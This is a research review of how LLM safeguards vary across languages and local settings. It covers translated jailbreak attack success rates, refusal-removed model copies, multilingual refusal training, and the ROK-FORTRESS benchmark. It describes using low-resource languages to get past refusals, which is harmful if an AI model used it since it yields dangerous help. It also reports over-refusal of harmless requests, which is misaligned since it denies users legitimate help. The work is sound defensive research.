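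Translation quality is a further problem. Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan language families, both African, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Migone warns that this ordering is confounded with degenerate translations, in which the text has broken down, for instance into repetition. The differences between models are more reliable. They remained under every control that Migone applied, and bad translation alone is unlikely to explain them because all ten models received the same prompts.

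### A small test with no failures in English

Gaikwad's test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is much smaller, but its result is less likely to be due to random failure. Excluding the song-lyrics requests, the model gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 machine-translated prompts (9.3%), spread across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. It gave none to the 75 English originals, so the reverse rate is zero.

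In each language, between five and eight prompts failed in translation but not in English. If each failure were equally likely to occur in either language, five out of five would occur in translation about 3% of the time, and eight out of eight about 0.4% of the time.

Most of the failures involved requests with background text. When translated, these requests failed 19% of the time, compared with 4% for plain requests. Longer prompts create more opportunities for machine translation errors, which may account for some of the difference. The grader was also a small model, and Gaikwad notes that no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind the 24% failure rate for Yoruba requests with background text.

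Gaikwad compares the 9.3% with the 79% for GPT-4 in 2023 and suggests that safety training has improved since then. That may well be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the two tests used different models and prompts and counted success differently.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment* found a larger gap for the same Llama model. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time in English and an average of 18.5% of the time across six lower-resource European languages, with a high of 34.6% in Latvian. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the rate rose only from 3.3% in English to an average of 4.4% in those languages. Language models wrote the prompts separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the prompts themselves. The joint exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, in which human graders made the final judgments, found that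 safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English.

### When a model does not understand the question

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* measured understanding separately from harm, so that a harmless answer from a confused model would not be mistaken for safety. The study gave six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws heavily on English. More than half of the prompts were new ones about Nigeria. Two native speakers per language judged whether each answer in a sample was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

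| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: Yoruba | Harmful: Pidgin | Understood: English | Understood: Yoruba | Understood: Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
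| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |

Pidgin is a better test of this view than Yoruba because every model understood at least half of the Pidgin prompts. Four of the six models gave more harmful answers in Pidgin than in English. Only two did so in Yoruba, which seems to count against the view, but Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B understood just 8% of the Yoruba prompts, and Llama sometimes only repeated the question. Their low rates of harmful answers are therefore poor evidence that their safeguards work.

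The strongest evidence for this view is GPT-4o Mini's results in Yoruba. The model refused 47% of the prompts in English but only 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. The strongest counterevidence comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which understood more than 90% of the prompts in each of the three languages and was no less safe in the two Nigerian languages than in English. A model can therefore learn a low-resource language without losing its safeguards in that language.

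GPT-4o Mini was scored as understanding only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. The graders may have counted some of its short refusals as failures to understand, which would make the English figure too low. Each percentage comes from about 120 answers, so GPT-4o Mini's rise of 23 points is unlikely to be chance, but its rise of 5 points in Pidgin could be. None of the six models is a current frontier model.

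### Whether English-centred training causes the gap

The usual explanation, from Deng and colleagues, is that safety training does not properly cover all the languages a model can process. If that is right, a harmful request in Hausa may not trigger the internal response that leads to a refusal in English.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for this response in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At a chosen layer of the model, they averaged the internal numbers for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a list of numbers, *r*(English), that describes how harmfulness shifts the model's internal state in English. They calculated the same shift for each African language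 and measured how much of the English shift it reproduced:

retained share = [*r*(language) · *r*(English)] ÷ [*r*(English) · *r*(English)] × 100%

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A language whose shift matched the English shift exactly would score 100%. An unrelated shift would score about 0%, and a shift in the opposite direction would score below zero.

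The main results cover twelve combinations of three models and four languages. For directly translated prompts, eleven of the twelve scored below 10%, and six of those were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the prompts with local details changed the scores little. Averaged over all the African-language prompts, the probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal was about 1%, although this measure misses refusals in an unexpected language.

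These findings fit the proposed cause but do not prove it. Oppong and colleagues note that their method finds only correlations. They also note that the models break Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the numbers before any safety mechanism acts. Larger models may also behave differently.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, which covers 23 languages and three models of similar size, gives a different account. A dividing line learned from the models' internal representations of prompts in high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages nearly as well as in high-resource ones. The models still did not refuse the harmful prompts.

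The two findings may be compatible. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 in both languages, harmful prompts score 10 in English but only 1 in Twi, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. If scores vary little within each group, a 1-point difference is enough to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in Twi, but not to trigger a refusal. This cannot explain the negative scores that Oppong and colleagues found, though the two studies also differ in their languages and measures.

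If models do detect the harm, the weakness might be fixable without new training. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) argues this for attacks that change the script a message is written in. It proposes a wrapper that makes the model decode the message before answering it. It also argues that the bypass rates for such attacks on openly downloadable models overstate the harm.

### What multilingual refusal training fixes and what it costs

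Changing the training is a more direct test of the cause. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* started with two Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed. Averaged over 12 European languages, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 59% of harmful prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model to 68%. The team then retrained copies of both on pairs of answers to the same request, a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. They trained some copies only on English pairs and others on equal numbers of pairs in all 12 languages.

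The larger model's results support the view. After English-only training, its attack success rate was 5.1% on average and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages lowered these rates to 0.5% and 1.5%. The smaller model did slightly better with English-only training, averaging 2.5% compared with 3.5% after training in all 12 languages.

The comparison is flawed because the 12-language set contained 34,668 pairs and the English set only 2,889. The larger model may have improved because it saw more examples, whatever their language. English-only training also removed most of the harmful answers from both models. When the team trained the smaller model on one language at a time, English gave the lowest attack success rates overall. A copy trained only on Latvian still gave harmful answers to 35% of English prompts. These results make it hard to attribute the gap to English being especially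 poor for teaching refusals.

English-only training had a different drawback for the smaller model. The share of answers in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so a Slovak speaker might get a safe answer in the wrong language. Training in all 12 languages also reduced this share. General knowledge scores barely changed, but correctness on short writing tasks fell, most of all in the lower-resource languages. Every preferred answer in the training set was a refusal, so training could also have made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

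Neuwinger and colleagues included harmless prompts in their training and measured over-refusal directly. They trained several small models on material in 44 languages, first to imitate good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers that each model had produced itself. The table shows results before and after both stages for four models that their developers had already trained. The maths column gives results on a test of school-level word problems.

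| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Attack success fell in every model, but Olmo refused about seven times as many harmless prompts as before. All four models also lost 7 to 16 points in maths. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that this loss is partly due to the quality of the general material mixed into the training, in which case better material might reduce it.

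The training and test prompts came from the same template method, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the format. On a separate set of red-teaming prompts, the rate of harmful answers also fell in all four models, but it was already at or below 2.1%. On a test of toxic language, two of the models improved and two got slightly worse.

The safety gains were almost as large in languages outside the training set, which is encouraging for the thousands of languages with no safety data. The result also suggests that the proposed cause is too simple if it means that a model can refuse only in languages in which it was trained to refuse.

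## The view that the language gap depends on the model and can reverse

Some researchers accept that many models are less safe outside English but doubt that this is a general rule. They argue that the size and direction of the gap depend on the model, and that some models are least safe in English. If they are right, the 2023 attack on GPT-4 showed only how that model behaved, and developers have to test their own models in each language to find where the models are weakest.

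The main evidence comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, in which a Stanford University team sent the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how randomly it picks words. The team collected ten answers to every prompt from each configuration, about 1.9 million in all. The configurations came from 16 models: six Gemini, four Grok, three GPT, two Claude and one DeepSeek. Most of these models were smaller, cheaper versions that developers sell alongside their flagship models, and none is a current frontier model.

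### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An attack success rate does not show why a model failed. A rate of 20% in Swahili might reflect a careless model, hard prompts, a language that gives every model trouble or a few bad translations. Exam designers have a similar problem, since a low mark may mean a weak student or a hard paper. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The Stanford team treated models as students, prompts as questions and safe answers as right answers:

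P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

P(safe) is the probability that a model answers a prompt safely in a given language. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The team estimated the values of the other symbols from the answers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Varies by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safely the model behaves in English | Model |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language | Model and language |
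| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | Prompt |
| γ | How much harder this language makes all prompts | Language |
| τ | How much harder this language makes this particular prompt | Prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the equation describes every other language by its difference from English.

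Suppose a library chatbot has θ = 1 and receives an easy prompt with β = −1 and α = 1. In English, P(safe) is σ(1 − (−1)) = σ(2), or 0.88. Suppose also that Swahili makes all prompts slightly harder (γ = 0.3) and this one harder still (τ = 0.7). With δ at zero, P(safe) falls to σ(1), or 0.73. A second chatbot is less safe in English (θ = 0) but more cautious in Swahili (δ = 1.5), so its P(safe) for the same prompt is 0.73 in English and 0.82 in Swahili. Translating the prompt therefore lowers P(safe) for the first chatbot but raises it for the second.

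The answers alone cannot fully separate these quantities. If every prompt became harder by the same amount in Swahili, the extra difficulty could belong to γ or to all the τ values. The team therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that their τ values were close to zero. They tested this method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had language-specific gaps. Under realistic conditions, 2.5% of the chosen 40 were wrong choices when a tenth of all prompts had such gaps, rising to 27% when half did. In the least favourable simulation, choosing at random would have worked better.

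The team also repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference instead of English. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. But any two lists of the 100 largest prompt-specific gaps shared only about 55 entries on average, so the study is more reliable for identifying models whose least safe language is English than for identifying prompts that cause problems in a particular language, such as Javanese.

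### Which models fail most in English

English produced the highest attack success rate for 22 of the 61 configurations.

| Models | Attack success rate across ten languages | Configurations that failed most in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

The clearest case of a reversal is Grok, which gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The difference was largest in the versions that answer without first writing out their reasoning, where the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the reasoning versions, they were 10.0% and 6.8%. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

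The count of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because several configurations of one model are not independent cases. Changing the randomness setting moved a model's overall rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, and the 20 Grok and DeepSeek configurations come from only five models. When the team used one configuration per model, six of the 16 models did worst in English. If language made no difference, English would be the worst of the ten languages for one or two models by chance. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the gap, which is probably small in absolute terms for DeepSeek, since its overall rate was only about 3%.

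English also had the highest rate when the team pooled all 61 configurations, but that average depends on how many of them are Grok. A better measure of how much language matters is how well it predicts an unsafe answer. The team scored predictions by how often they ranked a randomly chosen safe answer as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.50. Predictions based only on the language scored 0.53, and those based only on the model scored 0.70. The full equation scored 0.94. It scored 0.88 for a language left out of the data used to fit it, and 0.83 for a model family left out. For the omitted family, a simple table of how often other models answered each prompt safely in each language scored slightly higher, at 0.86. It seems harder to predict how a new developer's models will behave than how familiar models will behave in a new language.

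The team repeated the test with XSafety, a machine-translated collection, using 3,080 prompts, ten languages (six of them new) and one answer per prompt. Again, 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53 because technical errors had removed eight Gemini configurations. Eight Grok configurations that had previously done worst in English no longer did, while eight GPT configurations now did. The reversal is therefore not limited to Grok or MultiJail, but the direction of the gap seems to depend on the prompts and languages as well as the model.

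Whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was safer in English than in other languages also varied between tests. It did worst in English in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests. But when Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, gave it the MultiJail prompts in six languages, it was safest in English, with 7.9% of its answers unsafe, compared with 8.9% in Thai and 16.2% in Vietnamese.

### Why repeated answers matter

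The Stanford team chose ten answers per prompt after a simulation in which models differed only in their general level of safety. Safety level accounted for 24% of the variation in results with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. Thirty answers raised the figure above 85% but cost three times as much.

In the real data, the low-resource languages Javanese, Swahili and Bengali had the most prompts that got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers, and English had the fewest. This matters because attackers can try again. Suppose a model's attack success rate is 10% in both English and Javanese, but in English 10 of 100 prompts always work and the rest never do, while in Javanese each of the 100 works one time in ten. An attacker who sends every prompt once gets about ten harmful answers in either language. After ten attempts at each prompt, 10 prompts have worked in English and about 65 in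 Javanese.

A model that does worst in English on average could therefore still be easier for a persistent attacker to break in a low-resource language. This is less likely for Grok, whose failures were more consistent than those of safer models. Counting the prompts that drew at least one harmful answer in ten would be an easy way to check.

### Prompts with unusually large gaps

Low-resource languages also had more prompt-specific gaps. After allowing for each language's general effect, the team found that 44% of prompts were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

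*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* concludes that large gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, and that gaps are smaller for abstract harms such as discrimination. This would fit earlier research suggesting that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones. However, the evidence on theft comes largely from one prompt, which asks how to hot-wire a car. Theft accounts for 18 of the 100 largest gaps, with a mean τ of 4.02, and at least eight of those are this prompt in different languages. Without those eight, the mean falls to about 2.1, close to that for discrimination (2.17). The mean for weapons is still higher (2.70), but so is the mean for fraud (2.78), which is not obviously a physical harm. In XSafety, the largest gaps were for types of attack, such as prompts that try to replace a model's instructions.

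The car question also shows how a bad translation can change a prompt's meaning. The Bengali version asks how to warm up a car without turning off the alarm, and the judge model rated only 43% of the models' answers safe. Some of the answers rated unsafe may have been about heating. Another prompt, about drugging someone's drink, became one about stealing a drink. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into their languages and found that 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems. Together these make up 11%, a high share for translations done by hand.

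Overall, though, translation quality has a correlation of only about −0.10 with τ, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation (0.10 squared). Mistranslation matters mainly in extreme cases. Six severe errors were among the prompts with the largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. The Thai version of the car question was not one of the six, yet its gap was nearly as large as the Bengali version's, so mistranslation does not fully explain even that prompt. Some of the remaining gaps may have cultural causes. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers.

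### Whether the reversal is real

Attacks on Grok succeeded less often in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali than in English, and misunderstood questions seem to explain little of the difference. The Stanford team had GPT-4.1-mini check Grok's answers for signs of misunderstanding, such as asking for a translation or replying about something else. It found them in 2.2% of answers across the three languages, and in about 4% in Javanese alone. Leaving those answers out changed the attack success rates by less than one percentage point. The English rate remained at 22.3%, compared with 12.5% to 16.1% in the other three languages.

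This makes it unlikely that Grok refused because it understood nothing, but partial understanding is harder to rule out. The checking model had instructions to count any refusal of a harmful request as a sign of understanding. If Grok recognised one alarming word in a Javanese sentence and refused without understanding the rest, the refusal would have counted as genuine. The team also read 300 prompts and answers from the configurations that did worst in English. They found detailed harmful answers in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, which confirms the grades but does not show why Grok refused.

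Harmless prompts in the test set are a more serious problem. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts (14.3%) as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card online. The grading scale runs from a full refusal to detailed harmful help and has no category for a useful answer to a harmless question. A model that answers such questions in English and refuses them in Bengali could look safer in Bengali when it is only less helpful. At most, these 45 prompts could create a gap of 14 points, which is more than Grok's overall 10-point difference between English and Bengali but less than the 17-point difference in the versions that answer without written reasoning. Recalculating the rates without the 45 prompts would show how much they matter.

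Another possibility is that the prompts, which people wrote in English, lost force in translation, as Ford and colleagues suggested of their Spanish ones. The Stanford team gives three reasons to doubt this. The first is that if translated prompts were unfamiliar to the models, non-English answers should be less safe, not safer. But that applies to prompts that confuse safeguards, not to prompts that have lost their force. The second is that translation quality explains only 1% of the variation in τ. But the quality ratings mostly measure accuracy and fluency, and an accurate translation can still be a weaker attack.

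The third reason is stronger. All the models received the same translations, so weaker prompts should have made all of them look safer outside English, not just some families. This supports the claim that the gap depends on the model, but it leaves the reversal less certain. Suppose translation into Swahili lowers every model's attack success rate by 5 points. A model at 20% in English and 17% in Swahili would seem safer in Swahili, although equally forceful Swahili prompts would have succeeded 22% of the time. The models would still rank in the same order by gap, but the gap would appear reversed for some of them. XSafety leaves the same doubt because its prompts were also written in English first.

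The two effects together might explain Grok's results. Translation may weaken both a model's safeguards and the attack. A model with strong English safeguards has more protection to lose, so translation makes it less safe. If its English safeguards are already weak, the weakening of the attack may matter more. DeepSeek does not fit this explanation, since it was among the safest models in the study but was still least safe in English. The Stanford team suggests that developers may set different goals for helpfulness and safety, but it does not explain what happens inside the models. It also acknowledges that judge models may be biased between languages, that its method of choosing comparable prompts is imperfect, and that it lacked the resources to test openly downloadable models. To settle the question, it calls for prompts that native speakers write in each language and that remain comparable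 across languages.

### Whether safer answers are less useful

A model can become safer in a language by recognising more harmful requests or by being more guarded about everything. Yoon and colleagues tried to measure the second effect in four openly downloadable models. They compared each model with a copy from which another developer had removed the refusals, by finding the internal pattern associated with refusing and subtracting it from the model's parameters. They asked both versions harmless questions that look suspicious, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful.

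They define safety cost as the share of comparisons won by the copy without refusals, counting a tie as half a win. A share above 50% means that copy is more helpful, which suggests that safety training has made the model less useful. The table compares English with the average for Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The unsafe answers come from the original models' responses to the MultiJail prompts.

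| Model | Unsafe answers: English | Unsafe answers: other languages | Safety cost: English | Safety cost: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.9% | 13.1% | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 5.2% | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4% | 6.7% | 17.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.7% | 7.0% | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the safety cost is consistently higher for people who use other languages than for English speakers. Their results support this for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 but not for Llama-3.3, where the difference is negligible, or for Qwen3, where the cost is higher for English speakers. Even for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, the safety cost is below 50% in both columns, so the original model was usually more helpful than the copy with its refusals removed. Removing the refusals may have damaged the copies in other ways. The original Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 lose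 some of their advantage over the copies outside English, which is a weaker finding than a loss of usefulness.

That finding holds up fairly well. On ordinary requests with no suspicious wording, the extra penalty outside English fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so most of it arises on sensitive-looking questions. Comparing only answers of similar length reduced it from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. An over-refusal rate would have missed much of the difference, because in two of the three sets of questions the copies refused about equally often, and the preferred answers were mostly chosen for more practical detail or broader coverage.

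The four models show no consistent trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Qwen2.5 was slightly safer outside English and lost some of its advantage in helpfulness, which fits a trade-off, but Gemma-3 lost more of its advantage and was slightly less safe. With 315 prompts per language, differences of one or two percentage points in the rate of unsafe answers may be due to chance. Yoon and colleagues found that removing Qwen3's refusals raised that rate by 72 points in English and by 65 to 72 points in the other languages, so its safeguards must have been working in all of them. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation that Qwen3's penalty is smaller outside English because its safeguards fail to activate there.

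Yoon and colleagues also trained two copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, that differed in only 20,000 training examples. One copy received English safety examples and the other received ordinary instructions in several languages. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. English safety training seems to have made this model more guarded mainly in English, the opposite of what happened with Gemma-3. This loss of usefulness therefore varies by model, much as the attack success rate does.

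The method requires access to a model's parameters, so Yoon and colleagues could not apply it to Grok. We therefore don't know whether Grok is better at recognising harm in Bengali or just refuses more requests of any kind in that language. Testers could find out without the parameters by sending it harmless prompts that closely resemble the MultiJail ones in both languages and comparing how often it refuses them.

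### What developers' summaries report

If the gap depends on the model, a buyer would learn most from the developer's own refusal rates in each language, for both harmful and harmless requests. Few of the releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited came with multilingual safety results, and the headline results of newer releases don't help much. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, gives overall findings without a breakdown by language. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The card also states that "output quality varies by language", but its multilingual section covers GMMLU and MILU, which test knowledge and understanding rather than safety.

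The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports that, overall, the model rarely refused harmless requests and handled single harmful messages slightly less safely than Claude Opus 5, mainly when the messages concerned illegal substances. An overall rate can hide a large gap between languages in either direction. If 90% of a test's prompts are in English and 10% in Javanese, a model that fails on 2% of the English prompts and 20% of the Javanese ones has an overall failure rate of 3.8%, as does a model that fails on 4% of the English prompts and 2% of the Javanese ones.

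## The view that local setting matters as well as language

Most of the tests described so far change the language of a request and keep its content fixed. Some researchers argue that the content should change too, because the harm an answer can do depends on local laws, institutions, customs and the materials people can get. If they are right, a developer could translate its English tests perfectly into Korean and still not know how its model handles requests about Korea.

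### Why an accurate translation can test the wrong thing

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, give the example of flag burning, which some countries protect as free speech and others punish as a crime. Even if a prompt about it is translated accurately, a grader who applies American law to the answer will judge it by the wrong standard. Tests for prejudice have a similar problem. Americans tend to associate drug use with poverty, while Koreans tend to associate it with wealth, so a translated American test would look for a stereotype that few Koreans hold.

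Some harms have no English prompt to translate. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that falsely linked North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising, a 1980 revolt against military rule in South Korea. This falsehood is damaging in South Korea, but someone writing harmful prompts in California would be unlikely to think of testing for it.

The library's chatbot could fail in the same way. It might keep the endings of Agatha Christie's novels secret in Korean but give away the endings of Korean crime novels. A Korean translation of the English test would miss this if it asked only about Christie's novels. Transcreation would replace them with Korean novels, but if the chatbot then failed more often, the tester would not know whether the language or the choice of books was responsible. To find out, she would also have to ask about Korean novels in English.

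### How ROK-FORTRESS separates language from setting

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to national security and public safety. The team came from the Korea AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. ROK stands for Republic of Korea, and FORTRESS is an earlier collection of English prompts. Of the 1,235 tasks, 739 came from FORTRESS and expert red-teamers wrote the other 496.

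The tasks cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons (389), crime and fraud (382), political violence (370), and leaks of military or infrastructure information (94). Each task has an adversarial prompt, a harmless counterpart and up to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer.

565 of the tasks aren't tied to a particular country, so they have only an English and a Korean version. The other 670 mention specific places, agencies or people, and each has four versions, with American or Korean details in either language.

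Native Korean speakers adapted the prompts by hand. They identified each local detail, replaced it with a Korean counterpart of similar function and scale, translated the result, and checked it by translating it back into English. For example, they replaced Groom Lake, a secretive American military site, with South Korea's Anheung test site. Adapting each task took 30 to 60 minutes, compared with 10 to 25 for a plain translation.

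An attack success rate counts a vague harmful answer and a detailed one equally. Lee and colleagues instead give each grading question a weight of 1, 2 or 3, using a ranking by Korean policy experts of how dangerous each kind of information is. Naming a specific item has a weight of 1 for chemical weapons but 3 for military leaks, where the name or location may itself be the secret. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores:

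harm score = 100 × (total weight of the questions answered "yes") ÷ (total weight of all the questions)

Suppose a task has three questions, weighted 1, 2 and 3, and the answer contains the first two kinds of harmful information but not the third. The answer scores 100 × 3/6 = 50. A model's overall score, *S*, is its average over all tasks. Three judge models vote on each question, but judges generally agreed less with people on Korean answers than on English ones.

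Lee and colleagues then compare the versions using three quantities:

language drop = *S*(English) − *S*(Korean)

setting drop = ½ × {[*S*(English, US) − *S*(English, Korea)] + [*S*(Korean, US) − *S*(Korean, Korea)]}

interaction = [*S*(English, US) − *S*(Korean, US)] − [*S*(English, Korea) − *S*(Korean, Korea)]

In the last two, the first word in each bracket is the language and the second is the setting. Here are some invented scores for one model:

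| | US setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 34 |
| Korean | 30 | 28 |

Switching from English to Korean lowers the score by 10 points in the US setting and by 6 in the Korean setting. Switching from the US to the Korean setting lowers it by 6 points in English and by 2 in Korean, an average of 4. The interaction is the difference between the two language drops, 10 − 6 = 4. If the two effects were additive, the interaction would be zero and the score for Korean in the Korean setting would be 24. It is 28 because changing the language makes less difference in the Korean setting.

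### Lower harm scores in Korean

The team tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and four Korean models. Harm scores fell by an average of 10.2 points with the change of language and 4.5 points with the change of setting, although the team had expected Korean details to get past safeguards that developers had tuned to Western ones. The models' overall scores ranged from 6 to 51.

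On the tasks without local details, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English, all but Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The largest drop was 28 points, for Mistral Large 3. Across the four subject areas, the average drop ranged from 7.9 points for weapons to 12.9 for leaks. Adding Korean details lowered every model's score in English and 11 models' scores in Korean.

These results support the claim that setting matters, but its effect was less than half that of language. They also suggest that a translated test with American details would, on average, slightly overstate the harm in these models' answers to similar requests about Korea.

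The evidence for an interaction is weaker. Three models seemed to have a statistically significant interaction, but some results may look significant by chance when researchers run 14 tests. After a correction for this, only the interactions for K-EXAONE (7.7 points) and Kanana 2 (7.0 points) remained significant. In both, as in the invented example, the language drop was smaller with Korean details. Both models are Korean, but the other two Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open, had small interactions in the opposite direction. So for most models, adding the two drops together would predict the score for Korean prompts with Korean details fairly well, although the test could have missed small interactions.

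It is also unclear what the setting drop measures, because it averages over differences that may have separate causes. Claude Opus 4.5 refused a request involving al-Shabaab, a well-known Somali armed group, but treated a similar request about a Korean criminal network as fiction. It also explained how to get an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about the Korean city of Incheon, citing local law. The first difference may come from the group's fame, and the second from the information the model has about gun laws. Lee and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common either kind of difference is.

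### Prompts tuned to American models, or caution in Korean?

Lee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lower scores in Korean. One is that the Korean prompts may be weaker attacks. Red-teamers had refined the prompts against Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama models until they worked well, but the Korean versions did not go through the same refinement. Such prompts often depend on a persona, a story or an emotional appeal, and a small change of wording or tone can spoil the effect.

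To test this, the team reduced every adversarial prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences and measured how often the models complied. The average language drop shrank to 0.9 points. The five closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, were still safer in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points. The five general-purpose open models became less safe in Korean, by an average of 6.0 points. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 were still safer in Korean, while the other two showed almost no difference.

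The smaller average drop is weak evidence for this explanation. The plain requests are measured by compliance rate rather than severity score, and the models complied only 9.6% of the time, which leaves little room for a 10-point drop. The reversal in the open models is stronger evidence, because a low starting rate can shrink a difference but not reverse it. Still, if the prompts worked only against the model families used to refine them, those families should have the largest language drops. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop, but its family was not used to refine the prompts. Gemini 3 Pro's family was used, yet that model had no significant drop. Any tuning was probably to English phrasing in general rather than to particular models.

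The split between closed and open models may not apply to other languages and harms. Lee and colleagues also reran MultiJail, which consists mostly of plain requests, on 13 models in ten languages. Four of the same five open models were slightly safer in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, by 0.1 to 1.5 points. The fifth, Mistral Large 3, was 8.8 points less safe.

The other explanation is that models are more cautious about everything in Korean. The table shows how often they refused the original adversarial prompts and the harmless version of each.

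| Version | Closed: harmful | Closed: harmless | Open: harmful | Open: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US or no setting | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Korean, US or no setting | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 10.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

The comparison between languages is fair, but the comparison between settings is only approximate because the tasks without local details appear only in the top two rows.

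In the top two rows, switching to Korean raised the closed models' refusals of harmful prompts by 4.7 points and of harmless ones by 4.3. The models seem to be more cautious in general in Korean, rather than better at recognising danger, which would lead them to refuse more ordinary questions from Korean speakers. However, the red-teamers wrote the harmless twins to be borderline, so the over-refusal rate for everyday questions is probably lower.

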